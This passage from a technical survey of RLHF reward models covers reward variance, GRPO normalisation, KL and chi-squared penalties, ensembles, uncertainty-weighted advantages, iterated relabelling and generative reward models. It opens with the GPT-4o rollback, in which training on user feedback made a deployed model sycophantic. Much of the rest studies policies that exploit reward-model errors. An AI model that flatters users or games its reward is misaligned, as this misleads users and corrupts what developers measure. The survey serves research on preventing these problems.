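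Before the update was released, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that reinforcement learning on a plausible mixture of rewards can make a deployed model worse by its developer's own standards, and that a short trial with real users can miss the problem. It also suggests that a reward signal can suppress a fault that returns when developers reduce the signal's influence.

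The OpenAI case doesn't establish that a reward model mispredicted people's judgements. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down into a reward, and the users in the trial did like the answers. A model trained to predict their approval might have been quite accurate. The error would then lie in the labels, because what people approve of in the moment can differ from what they would value on careful reflection. Willison (2025), a software and AI blogger, quotes OpenAI's first statement as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A gold-model experiment can't detect this kind of failure, because it treats the source of the labels as the truth. If the labels were at fault, training a larger reward model on more of them wouldn't have fixed the problem.

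The case also does not isolate the new reward signal as the cause, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data too. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its account includes no KL divergence and no curve of reward against quality, so readers cannot tell from it whether stopping the training earlier would have helped.

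## Which properties of a reward model make its scores useful for policy updates

Training a policy against every candidate reward model is usually impractical, so developers commonly compare the models' accuracy on held-out ranked pairs. This accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each pair. A policy update also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it uses only the scores of completions that the current policy generates.

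### When the scores are nearly equal

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy produces each a third of the time. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them almost the same score. A second spreads its scores out but ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly.

| True value | Compressed scores | Advantage | Spread-out scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
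| 0 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.52 | +0.01 | 3 | +1.67 |

If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and there is no KL penalty, a small policy-gradient step raises average true value at the rate

Σ π(y)² · (v(y) − v̄) · (r(y) − r̄)

Here v is true value, r is predicted value, and the bars mark averages over the policy's answers. The rate is 0.0022 for the compressed scores and 0.22 for the spread-out ones. With the spread-out scores, one step of size 1 raises average true value from 1 to 1.26. With the compressed scores, the same step raises it to 1.002, and reaching 1.26 would take about 120 steps.

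A KL penalty makes the compressed scores even less useful. With a β of 0.1, the best policy for those scores has an average true value of only 1.07, compared with almost 2 for the spread-out scores. The differences between the compressed scores are too small to outweigh the penalty, however long training lasts.

Which reward model is better depends on the policy. The reversed pair would do more harm if the policy wrote the best answer only 5% of the time and the other two equally often. Most of the update would then depend on the two answers that the second model ranks in the wrong order, so average true value would fall at first. (It would break even if the policy wrote the best answer about 15% of the time.) The compressed scores would still raise average true value, but slowly.

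Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove general versions of these results. They define reward variance as the variance of the predicted values of a policy's completions to a prompt. If it is low on average over the training prompts, the objective is flat, meaning that small changes to the policy barely affect it. The time needed to raise average value by a given amount is then at least proportional to

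(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance of a reward model's scores by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time needed to raise either predicted or true value ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy with a separate parameter for each answer, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while another that gets almost every pair wrong trains it quickly. The second model gives one excellent answer a high score and puts all the others in the wrong order. This example is extreme, and they don't conclude that accuracy is harmful. They show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of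 the sampled answers.

### Spread and accuracy in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true value. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, varying the share of ranked pairs that came from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which kept the order perfect but removed nearly all the spread on those prompts. They put all the scores on the same overall scale before training.

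| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on the dataset's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's completions | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

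The policy's true value rose much more slowly with the compressed model than with less accurate ones. The gain in true value after the first of six epochs correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Early in training, one of the learned reward models raised true value faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, though, true value levelled off sooner under the learned models, and could fall.

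These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. The compressed model had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, which partly explains why accuracy looks harmful, and the team notes that the relationship can differ with other reward models. In three variations, with a smaller policy, different initial fine-tuning or a different source of true value, variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true value, but still 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in predicted value. Variance is therefore a good guide to how fast predicted value will rise, but true value rises with it only if the scores are accurate enough.

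The team also trained several policies against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true value for three policies of about 1 billion parameters, and each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
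| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model, although the top two were nearly tied for Pythia. High reward variance was not enough to make a reward model the best choice. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in predicted value, but it was the least accurate on their completions and never produced the largest gain in true value.

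GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though narrowly for one of them. Picking the top scorer on RewardBench would have worked well for these policies. The best reward model can change with the policy, but these experiments are too few to show how often.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would fix the compression in the three-answer example, but Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Their preliminary tests with rescaled rewards showed the same trends as before. A single multiplier also can't help if the scores are compressed on some prompts and spread out on others.

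GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which rescales each prompt separately. In the example, the compressed model's advantages become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the other model's become −0.27, −1.07 and +1.34. Training on the compressed model now raises true value about one and a half times as fast as training on the other, because the compressed model ranks the outputs correctly and its narrow spread of scores no longer slows the improvement.

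This works only if the tiny gaps reflect differences in quality. Suppose the compressed scores also contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model then ranks the best answer above the worst only 61% of the time, and orders adjacent answers correctly only 56% of the time. Division makes the advantages as large as before, so the policy takes a full-sized step in a largely random direction, whereas the step would be small without division.

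Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes information about the size of the gaps between scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two completions, only the sign of the difference remains, so a gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 10. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives an example with eight completions, where seven have equal scores and one scores slightly higher. The seven each get an advantage of −0.35 and the eighth gets 2.47, however small the difference. If the differences between scores are no larger than the reward model's errors, those errors determine which completions get positive advantages.

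The same paper analyses dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This removes the arbitrary overall scale of the scores, but when a prompt's responses have similar scores, their advantages stay small.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the problem by treating a score as true value plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 on each of two prompts, and true value has a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second, then true value accounts for 80% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 4% on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores gives the two prompts equal weight. Without that step, the second prompt's squared advantages would total about a fifth of the first's.

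The paper tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its ArenaHard creative-writing score from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it also mostly improved results with two rewards that also encouraged variety, although one creative-writing score fell by about a point. On maths problems with an exact right-or-wrong reward, the division made little difference.

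Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores also has benefits. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) says it makes training more stable by stopping prompts with widely varying scores from dominating the gradient. It also limits the damage from a single extreme score. An example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) happens to illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer 8.0 and a long, heavily formatted one 20.0, and the average of the four is 9.0. Division changes the useful answer's advantage from −1 to −0.15 and the long one's from +11 to +1.66.

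Subtracting the average makes the useful answer's advantage negative, and algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation also subtract it. Pan and colleagues, who propose weighting scores by their estimated uncertainty, instead blame standardisation for this result. Division reduced the long answer's advantage from 11 to 1.66, and with four answers it could never exceed 1.73. This kept one bad score from overwhelming the rest of the batch, but it couldn't correct the update on this prompt.

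Another option is to skip prompts whose responses all score about the same. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that act over several turns, mostly with rewards for completing tasks. They sorted prompts by reward variance and measured what contributed to each update. Rewards contributed more as the variance grew, while the contribution from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus stayed constant. Updates on low-variance prompts therefore came almost entirely from those two terms, which are unrelated to the task. Training only on the prompts with the most variance improved performance across planning, maths, web navigation and coding. This filtering can still keep a prompt whose scores vary only because the reward model is wrong, so it's safer when a program checks the answers.

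### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Early studies disagreed about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that accuracy on human preferences was the best of their measures for predicting how much people liked the trained policy. A reward model's weaker results were also more predictive than its average, which they attribute to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, found that policies relied less on style when trained with reward models that were better at putting substance above style. But Razin's team cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen and others, 2024) among studies that found a more accurate reward model didn't necessarily produce a better policy.

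*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with a harder benchmark. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Each of 113 reward models then chose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

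They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. A version trained with DPO on one of the preference datasets used for the reward models averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, including preferences on the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
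| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Benchmark scores distinguished the bad reward models from the decent ones but didn't show which of the decent ones were better. In the first row, a 19-point difference on the benchmark corresponded to no consistent difference in the policy. The highest-scoring reward model, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but it barely improved the policy. Across the fourteen reward models left after excluding the three trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result works out to about −0.7.

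Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct derive from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, and a weaker KL penalty didn't remove it. They advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of using the finished reward model. They didn't measure reward variance or accuracy on the policy's completions during PPO, so the cause is unclear. Razin's Pythia policies improved with reward models built on Llama and Gemma, so a different lineage isn't always so harmful.

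Later results also suggest that simple accuracy is a weak guide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was 0.37 for the best benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for the others. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

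*R-Align* (2026) reports that a generative reward model's share of correct verdicts predicted policy quality poorly. A score based on both the verdicts and the model's reasons correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3. A reward model that reaches the correct verdict on a test pair for a bad reason may still misjudge the policy's next completion.

The way a developer turns a verdict into a score matters too. In a preliminary experiment for *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained an explicit and a generative reward model on the same preferences. The generative one ranked answers much more accurately but lost most of that advantage in reinforcement learning with the usual probability-based score. When the model reasons first, the probability often collapses and no longer reflects how much better the answer is. The team concludes that rewards need to preserve the order of the answers and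 the size of the gaps between them. However, their more successful method counts wins, which guarantees some spread in the scores when the answers have a clear order but can't distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

### What a policy update needs

In the formula for the three-answer example, a developer would want to check the sign and size of each answer's advantage and how often the policy writes that answer.

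**The correct sign of the advantage.** An error in a score matters most when it moves a completion across the group's average, because the update then changes that completion's probability in the wrong direction. If a reward model scores the worst, middling and best answers to a prompt 1, 0 and 3, it reverses one pair, but the best answer is still the only one with a positive advantage. Scores of 0, 3 and 1 also reverse one pair, but they give the best answer a negative advantage, halve the initial gain in true value and eventually lead the policy to the middling answer. Both reward models have the same pairwise ranking accuracy. A better test would measure how often the predicted advantages have the same sign as advantages calculated from people's grades of the same group of completions.

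A reward model's scores for completions of the same prompt need to differ by more than its typical error on that prompt. A developer can measure the variance of the scores without human labels, by sampling several completions to each training prompt, but needs some human judgements to tell real differences from errors. If the real differences are large compared with the errors, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores does little harm. If they are small, the developer can skip the division or drop the prompt.

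A reward model's scores are more useful for policy updates when they are accurate on the current policy's own completions. The formula weights each answer by the square of its probability, so errors on answers that the policy rarely produces have little immediate effect. Of the five learned reward models in Razin's experiment, the one that was most accurate on the dataset's completions (76.2%), which is the usual test, was the least accurate on the policy's (58.7%). Even a test on the policy's own completions goes out of date as training continues.

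## Whether penalties, uncertainty estimates and fresh labels keep predictions reliable

A reward model's predictions tend to get worse as the policy moves away from the completions people ranked. A developer can keep the policy close to those completions, give doubtful scores less weight, build a reward model that generalises better, or collect new rankings, the only option that adds human judgements.

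### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty relies on the reward model being accurate near the reference policy, and on KL divergence being a fair measure of how far the policy has moved from it. To apply the penalty, the developer only has to keep the reference model in memory and compute its probability for each sampled completion. Early stopping relies on the same assumptions but ends the run instead of holding the policy back. The developer can't tell when to stop from the reward model's scores, so people have to judge completions from several points in the run.

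Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their gold-model experiments. The policy converged earlier with the penalty, but it didn't reach a higher gold score at any given KL divergence.

The strength of the penalty, β, matters a great deal. Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarise Reddit posts, with a gold model as the source of true value. With a β of 0.001, the gold score collapsed. With a β of 0.01, it rose until the KL divergence reached about 100 and then fell. By the end of that run, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 21% of the time, up from 16% before reinforcement learning. Stopping at the peak would have prevented the later decline, but it couldn't have raised the highest score the policy reached.

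Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak and that developers should also penalise the chi-squared divergence, χ². If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's completions is ε², then for any policy

average predicted value − average true value ≤ √((1 + χ²) · ε²)

KL divergence alone gives no such bound. Suppose that ε is 0.01, and compare two policies with almost the same KL divergence.

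| Policy | KL divergence | χ² | Largest possible average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the best 13.5% of the reference policy's completions, in the same proportions | 2 | 6.4 | 0.027 |
| Writes one extremely rare completion 10% of the time | About 2 | 48 million | 70 |

The reward model could be very wrong about the rare completion without raising its average error much, because the reference policy almost never writes it. If scores and true values both lie between −5 and 5, the reward model can overrate the second policy by at most about 1, which is still far more than 0.027. A χ² penalty is large enough to rule out the second policy, while a KL penalty is the same for both policies.

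The χ² penalty also makes the best policy favour high-scoring completions less strongly. With only a KL penalty and a β of 0.1, one extra point of predicted value makes a completion 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. With only a χ² penalty, the extra point raises the completion's probability by a fixed multiple of its reference probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use both penalties together, which in DPO means replacing log z with z + log z, where z is π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). They prove that the rankings then need to cover only the policy that the developer hopes to match, whereas standard DPO needs them to cover every possible policy.

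However, χ² grows so fast that the bound is useful only close to the reference policy. The χ² divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, which is about 485 million at a KL divergence of 20. Ono's policy was still improving at a KL divergence several times larger, where the bound is too loose to rule out almost any error. A developer who wants to train that far has to make the χ² penalty tiny or go without the guarantee.

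### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same rankings from different random starting points. The models should give similar scores where the rankings determine which answer is better and different scores where they don't, so a wide spread can indicate that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests ways of lowering an answer's score when the models' scores differ.

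| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.43 |

B has the higher mean, but A has the higher minimum. If these are the only two answers in the group, B's advantage is +0.15 with the mean and −0.7 with the minimum, so switching from the mean to the minimum reverses the update. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. In this example, any multiple above 0.22 gives A the higher score.

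This only works if the models' scores are on a common scale, which rankings don't ensure. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores doesn't change how it ranks the two answers, but the minimum is then 1.9 for A and 2.4 for B, so B wins. The developer can prevent this by choosing one fixed answer to the same prompt and subtracting each model's score for it from that model's other scores.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, provide the theoretical case for pessimism. They assume that people's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true value is a weighted sum of known features. Their method keeps every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the rankings. It rates each policy by its lowest value under any of those weights, relative to a fixed baseline, and chooses the policy with the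 highest rating. If the correct weights are in the set, as they are with high probability, then for any other policy that the developer would be glad to match,

true value of the chosen policy ≥ its lowest value ≥ the other policy's lowest value ≥ the other policy's true value − its uncertainty

Uncertainty here means how much a policy's estimated value varies across the reward weights compatible with the rankings. When a policy is chosen with a penalty for uncertainty, its loss relative to another policy depends only on the uncertainty about that other policy. This is small if the rankings cover the other policy well, and the loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. It is useful that the chosen policy's own uncertainty doesn't matter, because a policy chosen for its high scores is the one most likely to be overrated. Zhu and colleagues also prove that choosing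 a policy on the ordinary estimate, without the penalty, carries no such guarantee. At any sample size, there are problems in which that policy's loss exceeds a fixed amount even though the rankings cover the best policy.

An ensemble of three reward models is a crude substitute for the full set of compatible weights, since all three can be wrong in the same way. If each model overrates a certain kind of answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 0.1% of the time. But if they learned the same mistake from the same rankings, they all overrate it, and taking the lowest score doesn't help. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors but didn't eliminate it, because the members shared some of those errors. Ensembles built from separately pretrained language models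 did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several language models takes far more compute.

Ensembles have given mixed results in policy training. Coste and colleagues found that they reduced overoptimisation. In Ono's later experiments, a policy trained against a three-model ensemble did worse than one trained against a single reward model in all four summarisation settings, but better in both settings with general instructions. The worst result was for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, whose win rate fell to 6%, below its level before reinforcement learning. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but members as large as the single model gave the same result. Ono's team were testing the ensemble as a baseline for their own method and may not have found its best settings.

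### Weighting updates by the reliability of each score

Two methods from 2026 estimate how reliable each score is without training several reward models, then change the completion's advantage instead of its score.

Pan and colleagues train a reward model on grades to predict a range of grades for each answer. The model outputs several quantiles of the grade people might give, such as the value that the grade has a 10% chance of falling below, and uses the median as the score. They then adjust the ranges on held-out data until the ranges contain the actual grade at a chosen rate, 90% in their experiments. This adjustment, called conformal calibration, requires no assumption about the shape of the errors.

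During policy training, the width of the range gives each score a noise variance. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate, s², of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

s² / (s² + noise variance) × (score − group average) / s

In the team's example of four answers to a request for a brief tip, ordinary GRPO gave the useful answer (score 8) an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one (score 20) an advantage of +1.66. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have a noise variance of 1, its advantage drops to +0.40, so it influences the update much less. But the useful answer's advantage also falls slightly, to −0.22, because the padded answer's score still counts fully towards the average. If the padded answer's noise variance rose above about 173, the estimate of s² would fall to zero and the whole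 group would have almost no effect on the update. The method therefore limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't correct the comparison with the other answers.

Pan and colleagues tested whether their ranges show which predictions to trust. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variation in grades that the predictions explained.

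| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The lead over the best competitor is small but consistent. Part of it may come from better predictions instead of better uncertainty estimates, since R² reflects both. The paper's abstract claims less exploitation of the reward model and better policies, but the experiments cover only prediction, and the team leaves broader tests of policy training to future work. The calibration holds only for answers like those in the held-out set. The developer most needs the ranges when the policy writes something different, but they may then be too narrow.

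Ono and colleagues instead ask how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of an advantage. With a reward model of the form η · φ(x, y), an answer's advantage is η · (φ − φ̄), where φ̄ is the group's average representation. Moving the weights η by a distance ε can change the advantage by at most ε times the length of φ − φ̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

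Δ = |advantage| / length of (φ − φ̄)

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With an ε of 0.4, three answers might change as follows.

| Answer | Advantage | Distance from the average representation | Δ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Q | 1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| R | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

P keeps most of its advantage. Q has the same score as P but is unlike the rest of the group, and R is barely above average, so the method reverses the sign of both their advantages. This goes further than caution requires, since doubt about the sign would justify ignoring an answer, not pushing the policy the other way. The team sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the answers, between 10% and 50%, is reversed, and these could include an excellent but unusual answer.

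The method assumes that the reward model is more often wrong about answers with a small Δ. Ono and colleagues checked this before training and found that advantages with a larger Δ more often had the same sign as the gold model's. They then trained policies with SignCert-PO and four alternatives. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer.

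| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
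| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. BSPO discourages completions that the policy that generated the training data would rarely write. AdvPO lowers scores using an uncertainty estimate that requires the reward model's training data.

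SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. Its clearest gain was with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on general instructions, where ordinary training lowered the win rate by 11 points and SignCert-PO raised it by 11. The exception was the same policy on summaries, where SignCert-PO did no better than Dr.GRPO and BSPO was well ahead. At 3 billion parameters, SignCert-PO beat the next best method by only one or two points. It helped most when the reward model had learned from few comparisons.

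SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty. When the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The team also chose every method's settings by their gold-model win rates on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. When they re-scored the smallest policies with two other judges, the methods ranked in the same order.

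SignCert-PO accounts only for changes to the reward model's last layer. If the representation φ leaves out something people care about, no change to η will reveal the problem, and a badly misjudged answer can have a large Δ.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's completions

New rankings of the policy's own completions address errors shared by every reward model trained on the old data. Bai and others at Anthropic collected new labels repeatedly in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable among high-scoring completions, which were rare in the old data. Relabelling relies on people judging the new completions well and on the policy not changing too much between rounds.

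*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well collecting fresh labels works over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marked the better one. The team trained a small proxy reward model on these labels and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

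In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model still had a positive gold score at that KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but only slightly after the third. Wolf and colleagues plot this recovery but do not tabulate it, so exact figures for each round are unavailable. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Within each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again as the policy's outputs became less like the completions that the gold model had just compared.

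How much a round recovers depends heavily on where the policy starts.

| Starting policy in each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned model | Gold score improved each round, with smaller gains after the third |
| A blend of the last round's starting and final policies | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs never recovered |
| The last round's final policy | Overoptimised again in the second round; average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth |

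A better reward model doesn't readily undo what the policy learned from a worse one. Long optimisation had also made the policy's output less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Restarting from the original model avoids both problems but discards the policy training from earlier rounds.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than training it on only the newest 1,000 or on a mixed sample of the same size. Part of that lead comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the first had 1,000. But the reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number, so the source of the completions matters as well as the quantity.

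The team also tried keeping the reward models from earlier rounds, but averaging their scores or parameters did no better than using the latest model alone. When the proxy reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, taking the lowest score from any round's model did almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the comparisons from all rounds.

These percentages and curves come from very small models, and a reward model trained on only 1,000 comparisons is weak, so the first round left unusually large room for improvement. Each four-round run took about 35 hours on one graphics processor. For a commercial model, the main burden would be people's time and the delay while they work. Fresh labels also can't correct a fault in people's judgements, such as the preference for flattery that may have contributed to the GPT-4o rollback.

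An alternative that avoids collecting new labels is to retrain the reward model during the run on the old ones, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. Ono and colleagues tried this method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using only one seed. It raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6% with Dr.GRPO and from 60.0% to 62.3% with SignCert-PO. The method needs some old comparisons that resemble the new output, and it can't help with a fault that appears in none of them.

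### Generative reward models

Better generalisation would reduce the need for all these protections, and some developers hope to get it from generative reward models.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model in two stages. The model first learned to write pairs of answers to prompts, using 400,000 pairs with the preference labels removed. It then learned from labelled pairs to output "A" or "B" for the better answer. This second stage used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct letter at 90% instead of 100% to discourage overconfidence. GRAM doesn't write out any reasoning. It scores an answer in the usual way, by the probability that it beats a reference answer, and averages this over both orders of presentation.

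The table separates accuracy on data like the training data from accuracy on two other benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment. The last column gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's win rate against GPT-4 after PPO training with the reward models. The win rate was 4.6% before PPO.

| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment | Policy's win rate after PPO |
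|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | Not reported |
| Explicit, with an added text-prediction loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 5.3 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 6.8 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 8.8 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 12.6 |

On familiar data, the plain explicit model beat the plain generative one by 2.5 points. On the other benchmarks, it lost to the plain generative model by 4 to 6 points and to GRAM by 9 to 11 points.

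GRAM also did best in policy training, where a separate reward model stood in for true value. The scores it gave GRAM's policy rose, while those for the other policies began to fall early in training. But the plain generative model led the explicit one by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. That fits the *RRC* experiments, in which a generative reward model lost most of its advantage when the policy trained on the same kind of probability score. GRAM's gain in policy training therefore seems to come mostly from its first training stage and the label smoothing, and less from the generative format.

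The first stage may also reduce the number of fresh labels needed. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, GRAM ranked 75.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. A developer could include the policy's latest outputs in the unlabelled data, though Wang's team didn't test this during reinforcement learning.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to write out a judgement before giving a verdict. For a chat prompt, the model lists weighted criteria and assesses both answers against them. For a maths or coding prompt, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own. The model first learned to imitate about 9,000 written judgements from stronger language models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the verdict in the preference data. The assumption is that learning a method of judging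 carries over to new answers better than learning to go directly from text to verdict.

Chen's team compared this with training the same 32-billion-parameter model to give only the verdict.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Written judgements first, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The model in the middle row was trained on the same written judgements, so the stronger models' help can't explain RM-R1's lead over it. Reasoning before the verdict made almost no difference on RewardBench but added 2.4 points on RM-Bench and 7.6 on RMB. Accuracy also rose when Chen and colleagues allowed a 14-billion-parameter version to use more tokens for reasoning, up to 8,192.

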